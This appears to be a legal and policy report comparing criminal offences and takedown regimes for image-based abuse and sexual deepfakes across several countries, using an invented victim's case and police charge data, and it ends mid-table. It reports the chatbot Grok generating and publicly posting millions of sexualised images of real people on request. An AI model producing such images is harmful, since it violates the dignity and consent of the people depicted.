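# Criminal penalties and regulator takedown regimes: what image-based abuse shows about governing AI-enabled harms

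## Image-based abuse and the two ways the law responds

Image-based abuse means creating, sharing or threatening to share an intimate image of someone without their consent. The image may be real, such as a picture once sent to a partner or a video filmed in secret. It may also be a sexual deepfake, a synthetic or altered intimate image of a real, identifiable person. Threats count even if nobody ever posts anything. A threat made to get money or more images is usually called sexual extortion, or "sextortion". Older laws and news stories use the term "revenge porn", but many perpetrators are not seeking revenge. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) reports that activists also object to the term "deepfake pornography" because the word "pornography" implies consent.

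Governments respond in two main ways. Under a criminal regime, police investigate and courts punish the person who makes, shares or threatens to share the material. Under a removal regime, a regulator, a court or the victim can require a service such as a social network to take the material down, and the service faces penalties if it fails.

An invented case shows what each legal response has to deal with. Joanne is a swimming coach whose photograph is on her club's website. A former member uploads it to a nudify tool, an app or website that turns a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. He posts the result, with her name, on an anonymous forum run from another country. One reader copies it to a social network, another posts it in a group chat, and a third saves it to his phone. A search engine indexes the forum page. Nine days after the first post, a parent at the club looks Joanne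 up, finds the picture and tells her. That evening the man who saved it writes to her from a new account, demands $500 and threatens to send it to her employer. At least five copies now exist, including one on the former member's computer, and Joanne knows about two of them.

### What AI changed

People have long faked nude photographs, but in December 2017 Reddit users began using a face-swap model to put women's faces onto nude bodies. For some years this took expertise, so a small number of skilled people made most of the material and mostly chose female celebrities, according to *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026). Easier tools existed even then. Ding and colleagues report that DeepNude, a 2019 undressing app, had more than 95,000 active users. It could not produce nude images of men because its makers had trained it only on images of women.

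Image generators of the 2020s removed most of the remaining work. Researchers at the University of Florida (2026) examined 20 popular nudify sites and found that they could produce a nude or sexualised image from one photograph in under 30 seconds. Most of the sites explicitly targeted women. Prices also fell. An article from USENIX, an association of computing researchers, gives an average of $0.64 on nudify sites, against $87.50 for a video commissioned on MrDeepFakes, once the leading forum for sexual deepfakes. The products are not quite the same, since the MrDeepFakes buyer was paying for a video and another person's labour, but the difference may not matter to a buyer who wants to humiliate someone.

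Cheap tools widen the pool of possible victims to anyone with a photograph online. Cui and colleagues collected 24,105 AI-made sexual items from one board of 4chan, an anonymous forum, over 41 days in early 2026. Non-celebrities were the targets in 55.8% of them, compared with 4.7% in earlier studies. Some of that difference comes from the choice of site, because MrDeepFakes restricted its users to celebrity targets and 4chan has no such rule. The classifier that separated celebrities from everyone else was only 88% accurate on a test set of 100 images. Still, requests for non-celebrities on the board outnumbered requests for celebrities by nearly three to one, which is hard to explain by classification error.

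The number of images can also grow very fast now, particularly when one company runs both the generator and the platform where people post. From 31 December 2025 to 8 January 2026, users of the social network X asked its built-in chatbot, Grok, to undress or sexualise people in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, New York Times, 2026) counted 4.4 million Grok images in those nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before, and estimated that at least 1.8 million were sexualised images of women. By comparison, MrDeepFakes held 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. However, "sexualised" is a broader category than "intimate". Many of the requests were for bikinis, and the reporters could not establish who had consented, so the number of images that would break a given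 country's law is lower by an unknown amount.

Much of the 4chan material came from open models, which anyone can download and run at home. The Stable Diffusion family produced about 42% of the images, and a model called Wan produced about two-thirds of the videos. This shift to open models also matters for both regimes, because no company sees the user's request and there is no service to notify until the image appears somewhere.

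### How common it is

The broadest survey, *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (Umbach, Henry and Beard, 2025), covered more than 16,000 adults in ten countries in mid-2023. It found that 22.6% had experienced at least one form of abuse since turning 18, by their own report. Threats were the most common type (14.5%), just ahead of being photographed or filmed without permission (14.2%). Of those surveyed, 12.3% said that someone had sent or shown their images to others, and 8.0% said that someone had digitally altered a picture to make it nude or sexual. The survey also counted stolen images, so its scope is slightly broader than the definition above.

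Xinhua's *1 in 15 adults experience AI-generated image-based abuse* (2026) reports that a team led by RMIT University in Melbourne surveyed more than 7,200 adults in Australia, Britain and the United States, and 7% had experienced AI-generated image-based abuse, including threats. The difference between this figure and the earlier 8.0% does not show a decline, because the surveys covered different countries and the older question included any digital alteration, even ordinary photo editing. The share may be higher among young people. ICMEC Australia's *AI- and non-AI online child sexual victimisation, disclosures and help seeking*, which draws on a national survey of 1,894 people aged 16 to 18, reports that AI was involved in more than one in four cases of image-based child sexual abuse.

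In the RMIT survey, men reported AI-generated abuse at more than twice the rate of women, 10.2% against 3.8%. Audits of public websites show the opposite pattern, by a wide margin. In *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, Shultz (2026) searched for all 5,872 sitting members of national parliaments in the European Union and linked 138 women and nine men to sexual deepfakes, or about one woman in fourteen and one man in five hundred.

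Both can be right. Surveys record only what people know has happened to them, and Umbach and colleagues suspect that women less often find out, for instance when men share images privately. Men are also frequent targets of sexual extortion, where the victim always finds out. Surveys also count a joke among friends and a campaign of humiliation as one case each, and women in both surveys reported worse effects. The audits are imprecise too. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) repeated the audit for the European Parliament in *Targeted and Ignored*. They linked 50 members to sexual deepfakes but found live manipulated images of only eight, all women. Many of the others appeared on pages that set a politician's portrait beside a link to a nudify tool, or in leftover search results.

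### How the two regimes differ

| | Criminal regime | Removal regime |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it targets | The person who made, shared or threatened to share the image | The service that hosts or links to it |
| Who starts the process | Usually the victim, by going to the police; prosecutors then decide whether to charge | Usually the victim, by reporting to the service or a regulator |
| Standard of proof | High: in common-law countries, proof beyond reasonable doubt that this person committed the offence | Lower: often the civil standard, or a statement made in good faith |
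| What success means | A conviction, and fewer people willing to offend | The image gone from the service, soon and permanently |

Most of the practical differences come from the first and third rows. To convict anyone in Joanne's case, the police must identify who was behind an anonymous post and then prove it. A regulator can write to the social network without knowing who made the picture. That makes removal faster in principle, but the decision may be made on little evidence, which raises the chance of deleting something lawful. Removal also changes nothing for the former club member, who still has the file on his computer, while a conviction does nothing by itself about the group chat.

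The second row shows a weakness the regimes share, which is that they rely on victims to act. Shultz points out that Italy's deepfake offence of October 2025 applies only if the victim files a complaint, and Shultz and colleagues criticise the EU's removal rules for depending on victims to find the images and report them. Many victims do not report the abuse. In the ten-country survey, 38.8% of victims had reported it to the police, an agency or a service, while 30.9% had told nobody.

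Victims differ on what counts as success, and the same person may want both punishment and removal. When Umbach and colleagues asked people why they had reported the abuse, allowing several answers, 36.3% said they wanted the imagery taken down, 32.5% wanted the perpetrator punished and 24.3% wanted to learn who the perpetrator was. Victims' wishes can also change as a case goes on, as criminologist Gemma Stevens points out in RMIT University's *Without centring victim-survivors, image-based abuse laws fall short* (2026). Joanne might want only deletion in the first week but want a prosecution a year later, when the evidence may be gone.

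### How countries came to use both

Criminal law came first in most places. In England and Wales, Parliament made it an offence in 2015 to disclose a private sexual photograph or film without consent and with intent to cause distress. Similar "revenge porn" offences spread widely, and by 2025, 48 US states had laws on image-based abuse, according to Umbach and colleagues. The early offences were designed for cases where a bitter former partner shared a real photograph, and they fitted other cases poorly. In *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, found a range of motives in requests for deepfakes, including sexual gratification, control and public humiliation. A prosecutor who must prove one particular motive will lose some of those cases.

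Australia added a different approach in August 2018, when its online safety regulator, eSafety, began taking reports from the public and asking services directly to remove images. The number of image-based abuse reports it received each year rose more than tenfold in five years, and sexual extortion accounted for much of the increase.

Legislators have turned to sexual deepfakes since 2024, when France and Australia passed deepfake laws. In 2025 the United States adopted the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which creates federal offences and requires platforms to remove reported images within 48 hours. Britain now has a comparable deadline, but the EU has no fixed one. In *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, a survey of foreign law for the Northern Ireland Assembly, Bailie (2026) finds that many jurisdictions punish distributing a sexual deepfake and that a smaller but growing number also punish making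 or requesting one. Some of the newer offences of making a deepfake depend on consent alone and require no proof of motive. Several countries also let victims obtain compensation or a removal order.

Most countries that have legislated in this area now use both criminal penalties and takedown rules. If reports of abuse fell in the United States next year, the threat of prison, the 48-hour takedown rule, or both could explain the fall. The EU is preparing a ban on nudify tools, which would complicate the comparison further by adding an upstream duty, meaning a legal duty that applies to a tool's makers or suppliers before any victim complains.

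### Four ways to measure them

Speed is the time from a victim's report to a result, whether that result is a deleted image or a criminal charge. Police and court records give the times for criminal cases. For takedown regimes, the times come from regulators' records and from audits in which researchers report test material and time the response. The choice of start and end points matters a great deal. A service that removed Joanne's picture 48 hours after her report would meet the American deadline, but the picture would have been public for eleven days. Traces of the material may also remain in search results after it is deleted at the source. More than a month after the seizure of one large deepfake site, Shultz still found 47 of its records through Google.

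Outcomes for victims are harder to measure. They include whether the image stays down, whether the perpetrator stops, and how the victim fares afterwards at work, at home and in health. Most of the evidence comes from surveys and interviews, which cannot include people who never learned of the abuse. Interviews also tend to attract people who were badly hurt by it.

Both regimes can also affect lawful speech. Wrongful removal means taking down material that the law did not require anyone to remove, such as a news photograph or an adult performer's own work. A chilling effect occurs when people or services hold back lawful speech, such as a cartoon, for fear of penalties or removal. Court challenges and reversed decisions reveal some wrongful removals, but speech that was never published leaves no record, so estimates of chilling effects will always be rough.

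The last measure is reach, or how well a regime works against anonymous people and offshore services. A service is offshore if its operator, servers or assets are outside the country trying to enforce its law, as with the forum in Joanne's case. Enforcement cases show what happened when an authority tried to act against such people or services. Before-and-after studies can help show whether closing a site reduced abuse or moved it to another site, tool or country (displacement).

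### Why no one has tested the regimes head to head

No study has randomly assigned victims to one regime or the other and compared the results, which would be the cleanest test. Researchers would have to deny half the victims a removal request that takes minutes, or ask them to stay away from the police. Randomising whole places is no easier, because a legislature passes a law for everyone in its territory at once and images cross borders anyway. The outcome would also be hard to observe, because many victims never report the abuse or never know about it. Researchers can randomise small parts of the process, such as which complaint form they use for a test image, but they would learn little about prison sentences from this.

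Comparing countries with and without laws is a poor way to measure the laws' effect. Umbach and colleagues chose their ten countries partly for differences in law. Poland, the Netherlands and Denmark, which they classed as lacking specific legislation, had rates of 13.6%, 15.0% and 17.6%, while Australia, the United States and Mexico, all with laws in place or pending, had 24.5%, 24.2% and 29.8%. The higher rates probably arise because legislators act where the problem is already large, or because public debate about a law teaches people to recognise what happened to them. Attitudes to nudity also differ between these countries. In a study of parliamentarians, Shultz did not find lower exposure in countries with deepfake laws, but several of those laws were only a year or two old, and the websites were open to users everywhere. Umbach and colleagues propose adding questions on image-based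 abuse to the crime surveys that some countries already repeat, so that researchers could at least see whether rates within a country change after its law does.

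## What the criminal offences and removal laws provide

Laws on image-based abuse punish very different acts in different countries. In South Korea, a person can go to prison for watching a sexual deepfake of an adult. Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act in the United States, a person who makes one commits no offence unless he publishes it or threatens to. Removal laws differ mainly in who decides that an image must be removed and when the deadline starts to run. The hypothetical case of Joanne helps show these differences because the former club member, the readers who copied his picture and the man who later threatened her each did something different with it.

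### Making and keeping the image

In England and Wales, the former member commits a crime as soon as the nudify tool returns the picture, even if he never shows it to anyone. Section 138 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, in force since 6 February 2026, makes it an offence to create a fake intimate image of an adult intentionally, without consent and without a reasonable belief in consent. The result must look like a photograph or film, so the offence does not cover drawings. It also does not cover cropping or brightening a genuine nude photograph without adding anything intimate to it. A reasonable excuse is a defence, but the defendant has to prove it.

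Section 138 also makes it an offence to ask for such an image, even if nobody fulfils the request and wherever in the world the person asked is. A man in Leeds who posts a colleague's photograph on 4chan and asks strangers to digitally undress her is guilty even if all of them live abroad and ignore him.

South Korea also punishes creation and, unlike the other three countries, punishes people who only keep or view the result. Bailie reports maximum terms of seven years for making a sexual deepfake and three years for possessing, buying, saving or watching one. The man who saved Joanne's picture would have committed an offence there before he wrote to her. Until 2024, South Korean prosecutors had to prove that the maker meant to distribute the image. The National Assembly dropped that requirement after reports that Telegram groups were trading sexual deepfakes of students and other ordinary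 women.

Australia's 2024 federal offence does not cover creating an image without transmitting it, because the federal parliament has power over telecommunications but no general power over crime. Creating the image is only an aggravating factor once the person has transmitted it. Some states punish creation itself. According to Bailie, Victoria and New South Wales do so with up to three years in prison, and South Australia with up to two. Coverage also varies in the United States. Section 2 of the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act does not criminalise privately creating an image of an adult, but Florida punishes generating one with up to five years in prison and Texas with up to one.

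The case for a creation offence is that police can act before the picture spreads, and that a victim who finds a folder of fakes on a housemate's laptop has a crime to report. The main weakness is that private creation is hard to detect, especially when people run open models at home. Police will probably find most cases while searching a device for another reason.

### Sharing it

The rules on sharing are more alike. In England and Wales, section 188 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* replaced the 2015 "revenge porn" offence on 31 January 2024. It makes it an offence to share a photograph or film that shows, or appears to show, another person in an intimate state without their consent and without a reasonable belief that they consent. The words "appears to show" extend the offence to deepfakes. Sharing means giving or showing the image to someone by any means, including posting it in a group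 chat or forum, or showing it to someone in person on a phone.

This section exempts reposting a film that an adult performer has already published willingly, and sharing an ordinary family photograph of a child in the bath. Neither exemption covers the readers who copied Joanne's picture, because she never agreed to its first publication. The *Online Safety Act 2023* also provides that an internet service does not itself "share" what its users post, so the social network commits no sharing offence by hosting the picture. The removal regime therefore needs separate duties for services.

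Whether AI images that stop short of full nudity are legal depends largely on how the law defines an intimate image. English law covers bodies in underwear or see-through clothing but excludes what people ordinarily see in public. A fake picture of Joanne in a bikini would probably be legal, and one of her in lingerie would not. This distinction could determine whether many of the Grok images are legal.

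The American offence is narrower. It generally requires visible nudity or sexual conduct, and a "digital forgery" must be indistinguishable from a genuine image to a reasonable person. A crude fake that Joanne's whole club recognises as fake may humiliate her just as much, but it falls outside the definition. The prosecutor must also show that she had not voluntarily exposed what the picture depicts in a public or commercial setting, that the picture is not a matter of public concern, and that publication was meant to cause harm or did cause it.

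### What the prosecutor has to prove about intent

Suppose the reader who copied the picture to the social network tells police he thought Joanne was a willing model. In England and Wales, his belief must be reasonable, and the court considers any steps he took to check. He took none, and the picture came from an anonymous forum with her full name attached, so the court would probably find his belief unreasonable. In Australia, the prosecutor must prove that he knew she did not consent or was reckless about it, meaning he saw a substantial risk and unjustifiably went ahead. A man who never thought about her consent is therefore more likely to be acquitted in Australia than in England.

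American prosecutors must show that the defendant knowingly published the image without Joanne's consent. They do not need to prove malice if the publication caused her psychological, financial or reputational harm. In South Korea, prosecutors must prove that the defendant intentionally acted against the will of the person shown, but they do not need to prove a particular motive.

In England and Wales, the basic sharing offence carries up to six months in prison, whatever the defendant's motive. The maximum rises to two years if the defendant wanted to alarm, distress or humiliate the victim, or acted for someone's sexual gratification. A jury that is unsure about the motive can still convict of the basic offence.

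### Threats

The man who demands $500 from Joanne commits an offence in England and Wales if he intends her to fear that he will carry out his threat, or is reckless about whether she does. Prosecutors do not have to prove that any picture exists. This matters for sexual extortion because a blackmailer can now claim to have a deepfake, or make one in seconds. The man's demand for money is also blackmail, which has a much higher maximum sentence of 14 years.

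The TAKE IT DOWN Act covers threats made to intimidate, coerce, extort or cause mental distress. The maximum sentence is 18 months for threatening to publish a forgery of an adult and two years for threatening to publish a genuine image. Australia's 2024 offence does not cover threats, so federal prosecutors would charge the man with using a phone or internet service to menace or harass her, or leave the case to a state. South Korea sets a minimum of one year in prison for threatening someone with such material.

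| | Conduct | Mental element | Is creation alone a crime? | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | Making or requesting a sexual deepfake; sharing or threatening to share an intimate image | No reasonable belief in consent; for threats, intent or recklessness about causing fear | Yes | 6 months for making, requesting or basic sharing; 2 years for threats or for sharing with a proven motive |
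| Australia (federal) | Transmitting sexual material of an adult | Knowledge of, or recklessness about, lack of consent | No, but it aggravates the offence | 6 years; 7 if the sender also made or altered the material |
| South Korea | Making, distributing, possessing, buying, saving or watching a sexual deepfake | Intent, with no need to prove a plan to distribute | Yes | 7 years for making; 3 for possessing or watching |
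| United States (federal) | Publishing or threatening to publish an intimate image or digital forgery | Knowing publication, plus intended or actual harm; for threats, a purpose such as coercion | No | 2 years for adult victims; 18 months for threats with a forgery |

If the maker of Joanne's picture never shows it to anyone, he faces a maximum sentence of seven years in Seoul, 14 times the six-month maximum in London. Courts rarely impose the maximum, so the gap in actual sentences may be much smaller. The English maximum could rise to 51 weeks if ministers bring an older sentencing provision into force.

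Because the English maximum sentence is low, only magistrates' courts can try the creation offence, and they must normally receive a case within six months of the crime. A victim could easily find out later than that, so Parliament allowed charges up to three years after the offence, provided they are brought within six months of the prosecutor having enough evidence.

A conviction does not automatically lead to the image being deleted. English courts can treat the image, and any device that holds it, as used for the creation offence, which makes it possible to confiscate the device. Section 102 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which ministers had not brought into force by August 2026, would let a court order an offender to delete every copy of the image he controls, along with other intimate images of the same victim. A court that declined to order this for the image in the case would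 have to give reasons. Breaching the order would carry up to five years in prison, ten times the maximum for creating the image. The section will not apply to offences committed before it comes into force.

### Australia: the regulator decides

Joanne can report the picture through a form on eSafety's website if either she or the person who posted it ordinarily lives in Australia, according to eSafety's *Image-Based Abuse Scheme Regulatory Guidance* (2024). She does not need to know who posted it or to have complained to the forum or social network first. Staff check that the picture is intimate, that she did not consent and that no exemption applies, such as use in court or for a genuine medical purpose. Deepfakes qualify, as does a stranger's nude photograph with Joanne's name on it, but drawings usually do not.

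eSafety normally starts with a complaint notification, a non-binding message that tells a service about material on it. It formerly called these informal requests, and it prefers them because it finds that services usually act on them faster than on formal demands. If a service has a history of ignoring such messages, eSafety can go straight to a legally binding removal notice. The Online Safety Act 2021 provides for three kinds: notices to the service where the picture appears (section 77), to the person who posted it (section 78) and to the company that hosts the service (section 79). Joanne's case could need all three, for instance if the forum's operator is anonymous but its hosting company has an address.

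The recipient must take all reasonable steps to remove the picture within 24 hours, or longer if eSafety allows. This deadline is half as long as the American and British ones, but it runs only from when eSafety gives the notice. If eSafety spends three days assessing Joanne's complaint and another two waiting for a reply to a complaint notification, the picture could come down six days after she complained, even if the service meets the deadline.

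The Australian scheme also applies to individuals, without a criminal trial. Sharing or threatening to share an intimate image without consent breaches a civil prohibition, and eSafety can respond with a remedial direction, which orders the person to take a specific step such as deleting the file from a laptop. This could deal with the copies on the former member's computer and the blackmailer's phone, which a notice to a website cannot remove. eSafety must first identify the men, however. It can require services to hand over a user's identity and contact details, but an offshore forum may not have them or may refuse.

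eSafety has limited power over sexual extortion. It generally cannot take regulatory action when the blackmailer is unknown and the image is not online, or when he has only sent it privately. In Joanne's case, it could pursue the public copies but might be unable to stop the threat involving her employer.

Someone who agreed to the publication of an intimate image can later object, and the regulator, eSafety, may then order its removal. In practice, eSafety gives low priority to images that people made for sale.

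Sharing the image, ignoring a removal notice and ignoring a remedial direction can each carry a penalty of up to 500 penalty units. At the A$313 per unit in eSafety's guidance, the maximum is A$156,500 for an individual and A$782,500 for a company, though the unit has since risen in value. That would be a significant sum for a small website but is trivial for the largest platforms. Both the service and the person who posted the picture can ask for a review of the notice, first within eSafety and then at a tribunal. Joanne has the same right if eSafety refuses to issue a notice.

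### The United States: the platform has 48 hours

Since 19 May 2026, section 3 of the US TAKE IT DOWN Act has required "covered platforms" to accept removal requests directly from victims, without a regulator deciding each case. According to WilmerHale's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Goes Live*, a law firm's guide for companies, covered platforms are either public websites and apps that mainly provide a forum for users' content or sites that publish non-consensual intimate images as a regular part of their business. The social network and the forum in Joanne's case would both qualify. A general search engine probably would not, and the Act excludes email.

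Joanne, or someone she authorises, sends a signed request that identifies the picture, explains in good faith that she did not consent to its publication and gives her contact details. The platform has 48 hours from receipt to remove the picture and make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies. A copy with a caption across it, or one flipped left to right, is arguably not identical and would need a new request.

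If the platform does nothing, Joanne can complain to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, through a website it set up for this purpose. The FTC can seek civil penalties of $53,088 per violation. That is modest for one picture, but the total could grow quickly for a platform that ignores thousands of requests. The Act does not let Joanne sue the platform herself for missing the deadline.

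The Act's incentives all favour removal. A platform risks a penalty if it leaves an unlawful picture up, but a safe harbour protects it from liability if it takes down a lawful one in good faith. WilmerHale advises companies to consider this protection when designing their rules for urgent cases. The Act also gives the person who posted the picture no right of appeal, which has become one of the main objections to it.

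### The United Kingdom: a duty to run a working system

Britain adopted the same 48-hour deadline in section 100 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026. The section amends the Online Safety Act and covers search engines and services where users share content. In her report, Joanne must identify the picture, declare that it is an intimate image of her shared without consent, and give her contact details. She must also declare that the report is made in good faith and is true as far as she knows. The first version of the clause, described in the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026) in March, lacked this last declaration. Ministers had added it by April to deter malicious reports.

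The British text is broader than the American one in some ways. Services must deal with any other content they identify as the same or "substantially the same", so they should remove the flipped copy too. The search engine must ensure that people no longer find the picture through it, which would help with the lingering results that Shultz found after a deepfake site closed. The text also covers the group chat if it runs on an ordinary messaging app, although a service that cannot read encrypted messages will know only what someone reports to it.

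In another way the British rule is less strict. The statutory duty is to use proportionate systems and processes "designed to" take reported images down within 48 hours. Missing one picture is therefore not automatically a breach, though a pattern of misses would be strong evidence that the system is inadequate. The deadline also does not apply if the service considers that the picture is not illegal intimate content, or that the person reporting it is neither its subject nor acting for the subject. Because the Act takes its definition of this content from the criminal offence of sharing, a moderator is supposed to judge consent and the exemptions from a picture and a short form. Most moderators will probably rely on the victim's declaration unless something looks wrong.

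Joanne can make a fast-track complaint if the service rejects her report. The person who posted the picture can also complain about its removal, but only through the ordinary procedure.

Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the rules and can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. It can also issue a formal decision ordering the company to take particular steps, and ignoring such an order about intimate images without a reasonable excuse is now a crime. The justice minister, Baroness Levitt, told the House of Lords that senior executives could be personally liable (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2026). The British removal regime becomes criminal at this point, but the crime is defying the regulator and the defendant is a company or its manager. Levitt also promised regulations that would let Ofcom require services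 to publish their average takedown times.

As of December 2026, the 48-hour duty is law, but Ofcom's code on how to meet it is not final. Ofcom began consulting on the code only in late November, according to *Ofcom consults on forcing tech firms to remove non-consensual intimate images* (Ferguson, 2026). Other parts of the regime exist mainly as ministerial powers. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026), another law firm's summary, explains that ministers can appoint trusted flaggers to help services judge reports, and can create a national register of intimate images, with penalties of up to £3 million for services that break its rules. Levitt expected the first flagger to be the Revenge Porn Helpline, a British charity service for victims. The register cannot operate until ministers make detailed regulations.

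### How the law requires hash matching

A 48-hour deadline does little for Joanne if someone uploads the picture again on the third day. The usual answer is hash matching, in which software turns a known image into a short digital fingerprint, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of new uploads. A cryptographic hash finds only exact copies, because changing a single pixel changes the hash completely. A perceptual hash changes only slightly when the picture is resized or lightly edited, so it can find those copies too, but it also produces some false matches.

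StopNCII, run by the British charity SWGfL, lets a victim create the hash on her own device. Ofcom (2026) recommends it to services, which receive the hash but not the picture. Joanne could save the fake from the forum and hash it on her phone, and participating services could then block attempts to upload it. The hash would not help against a second fake that the former member generates from the same club photograph, because that would be a new image.

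Ofcom decided in May 2026 to add hash matching to its code on illegal content, and the measure took effect on 30 September. It covers services at high risk of image-based abuse if they are mainly pornographic, have more than 700,000 monthly UK users, or store and share files. It also covers large services at medium risk. Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026) requires covered services to check existing content within a reasonable time, and new content before users can see it or as soon as practicable afterwards. They should use perceptual hashes where possible.

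Several rules aim to prevent wrongful removal. If a hash entered the database without anyone confirming that the image was abusive, the service must review the first match before treating it as illegal. This will often apply to StopNCII's hashes, because the picture stays with the victim. After the first match, the service may remove further ones automatically if it trusts the technology enough, but people must still check an appropriate proportion. When a moderator finds that a hash belongs to a lawful picture, the service should try to get it deleted from the database. Every six months, the service must also review the balance between precision (the share of flagged images that are abusive) and recall (the share of abusive copies the software finds). A looser setting catches more cropped copies of Joanne's picture but also flags more holiday photographs.

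The measure applies only to content that users communicate publicly, so it does not cover private group chats, although the 48-hour duty extends beyond public posts. It is also not strictly compulsory, because under Britain's system a service need not follow a code of practice if it meets the underlying legal duty in another way. However, Ofcom has warned that companies without hash matching must prove that their alternative is equally effective. *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026) focuses on pornographic and messaging services, where Ofcom considers the risk particularly high.

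The other laws covered here are less specific. The TAKE IT DOWN Act requires platforms to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies but does not name a technology. The law firm WilmerHale recommends hashing as one practical way to show those efforts. In the EU, the Digital Services Act bars governments from imposing a general duty to monitor what users post. A court can still order a host to remove identical copies of a particular item, as the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in 2019.

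### The European Union: no fixed deadline

The Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, gives Joanne three routes to removal, none of which has a deadline in hours. Under Article 16, any company that hosts users' content must accept electronic notices about illegal material. In her notice, Joanne explains why the picture is illegal, gives its exact web address and her own name and email address, and confirms that she is acting in good faith. The host must acknowledge the notice, decide in a timely and careful way, and tell her the result and how she can challenge it.

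Liability rules put pressure on the host. A host is not normally liable for illegal content it does not know about. A notice that makes the illegality clear without detailed legal examination gives the host that knowledge, and it must then act "expeditiously" or lose its protection. Nobody has set a deadline in hours. A fake nude with Joanne's name on it should be an easy case, but an ordinary-looking amateur video may not be, since nothing in the video shows whether the people in it agreed to publication.

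Article 22 can shorten the wait by requiring online platforms to put notices from trusted flaggers ahead of others and decide them without undue delay. National regulators, known as Digital Services Coordinators, give trusted flagger status to organisations with proven expertise, such as a victims' helpline. The smallest platforms are exempt, so Article 22 may not help with an obscure forum.

Article 9 of the DSA sets the form and follow-up of orders from courts and public authorities to act against illegal content, but it creates no power to order removal. If a judge orders the social network to delete Joanne's picture, that power must come from other law, such as national rules on injunctions or criminal procedure. The order must state its legal basis, explain why the picture is illegal, give the picture's location and describe how the service and the poster can contest the order. The service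 must then report back without undue delay on whether and when it complied, and inform the person who posted the picture. The authority sends a copy of the order to its national coordinator, who passes it on to the coordinators of the other member states.

If the service ignores the order, national law again determines the punishment. If a country's law gives no authority the power to order the removal of a sexual deepfake, Article 9 does not create that power. This also limits comparisons between the number of DSA orders and the number of Australian removal notices, because national authorities issue DSA orders under their own powers, while a single regulator issues the Australian notices under one power.

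Another EU law, the 2024 directive on violence against women, should fill some of the gaps. It obliges member states to criminalise sharing intimate images and deepfakes without consent, and Bailie gives June 2027 as the deadline. As SCL's *Ofcom issues final guidance on protecting women and girls online* notes, the directive also aims to have such material removed promptly and requires governments to make binding removal orders possible. Until each country complies, Joanne's position depends heavily on where in the EU she lives.

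Fines for breaching the DSA itself, such as by having no working notice system, can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. A single slow decision is unlikely to lead to a fine. The DSA gives posters the strongest right of appeal of the four laws. Except on the smallest platforms, a user whose post is removed has at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge, and can then go to an independent dispute body or a court.

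| | Australia | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Target** | Services, hosting companies and individual posters | Public platforms for users' content | User-to-user services and search engines | Companies that host users' content |
| **Trigger** | Formal removal notice after a complaint or objection to eSafety | Victim's signed request | Victim's report with declarations | Notice from anyone, or an order under other law |
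| **Deadline** | 24 hours from the notice, or longer if eSafety allows | 48 hours from the request | 48 hours from the report | None fixed; hosts must act "expeditiously" once they know |
| **Penalty** | Up to 500 penalty units; five times more for companies | $53,088 per violation | Up to 10% of worldwide revenue; defying Ofcom's order is a crime | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover for breaching the DSA; national law for defying an order |
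| **Appeal** | Review by eSafety, then a tribunal | None in the Act for the poster | Complaint to the service, with a fast track only for the person who reported | Complaint to the platform, then a dispute body or court |

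## What police and court records show

Jones (2026), in *Intimate Image Abuse Research Reveals Rising Reports but Low Charge Rates*, reports that 25 police forces in England and Wales recorded 21,905 intimate image offences between July 2021 and February 2026. They charged or summonsed a suspect in 1,047 of them (4.8%). Refuge, a charity for women who experience domestic abuse, obtained the figures through freedom-of-information requests to all 43 forces, of which these 25 supplied usable data on outcomes.

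The figures are not a national total because they exclude London's Metropolitan Police, the largest force, as well as Merseyside and Kent. The study follows cases only as far as a charge, not to a verdict. It does not separate sexual deepfakes from real photographs, and the English offence of creating a deepfake came into force less than a month before the study period ended. The figures are therefore mainly evidence about how police handle sharing and threats.

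### Why the charge rate fell

In the year to June 2022, the 25 forces recorded 4,058 offences and brought 236 charges, a charge rate of 5.8%. In the year to June 2025, they recorded 5,151 offences and brought 233 charges, a rate of 4.5%. The rate fell because police recorded more offences while the number of charges hardly changed.

Nearly all of the increase came in the last year, and a change in recording rules explains some of it. Forces did not have to record threats to share an image as a separate offence until 31 January 2024. At the 11 forces that could separate threats in their data, the number of recorded threats rose by 344% between the first year and the last. Some investigations from early 2025 may also still have been open when the forces replied. The fall in the rate therefore probably overstates any decline in how well police handle each case.

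The flat number of charges is harder to dismiss. In January 2024, the new sharing offence replaced the 2015 one, and prosecutors no longer had to prove that the defendant meant to cause distress. If that requirement had been the main obstacle, charges should have risen. They had not by the end of the first full year, although images shared before the change still fell under the old law.

Charge rates also varied widely between forces, from 0.9% in Dyfed-Powys to 10.4% in Cheshire. Dyfed-Powys brought one charge from 112 offences, so its low rate could partly be due to chance. Chance does not explain Cheshire's high rate, because it brought 94 charges and a force charging at the average rate would have brought about 43 from the same number of offences. Neighbouring Greater Manchester brought 105 charges from more than three times as many offences. All three forces explicitly included threats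 in their figures, so differences in whether forces counted threats do not explain the gap. Even if every force had matched Cheshire's rate, about nine in ten recorded offences would still have ended without a charge.

### Where the cases are lost

Police in England and Wales close each case with a standard outcome code. Two codes for cases in which police identified a suspect but charged nobody together account for 12,265 offences, or 56% of the total.

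| Outcome | Offences | Share of all recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Charge or summons | 1,047 | 4.8% |
| Suspect identified, but the victim did not support police action or withdrew support | 6,848 | 31.3% |
| Suspect identified and victim supportive, but evidential problems | 5,417 | 24.7% |
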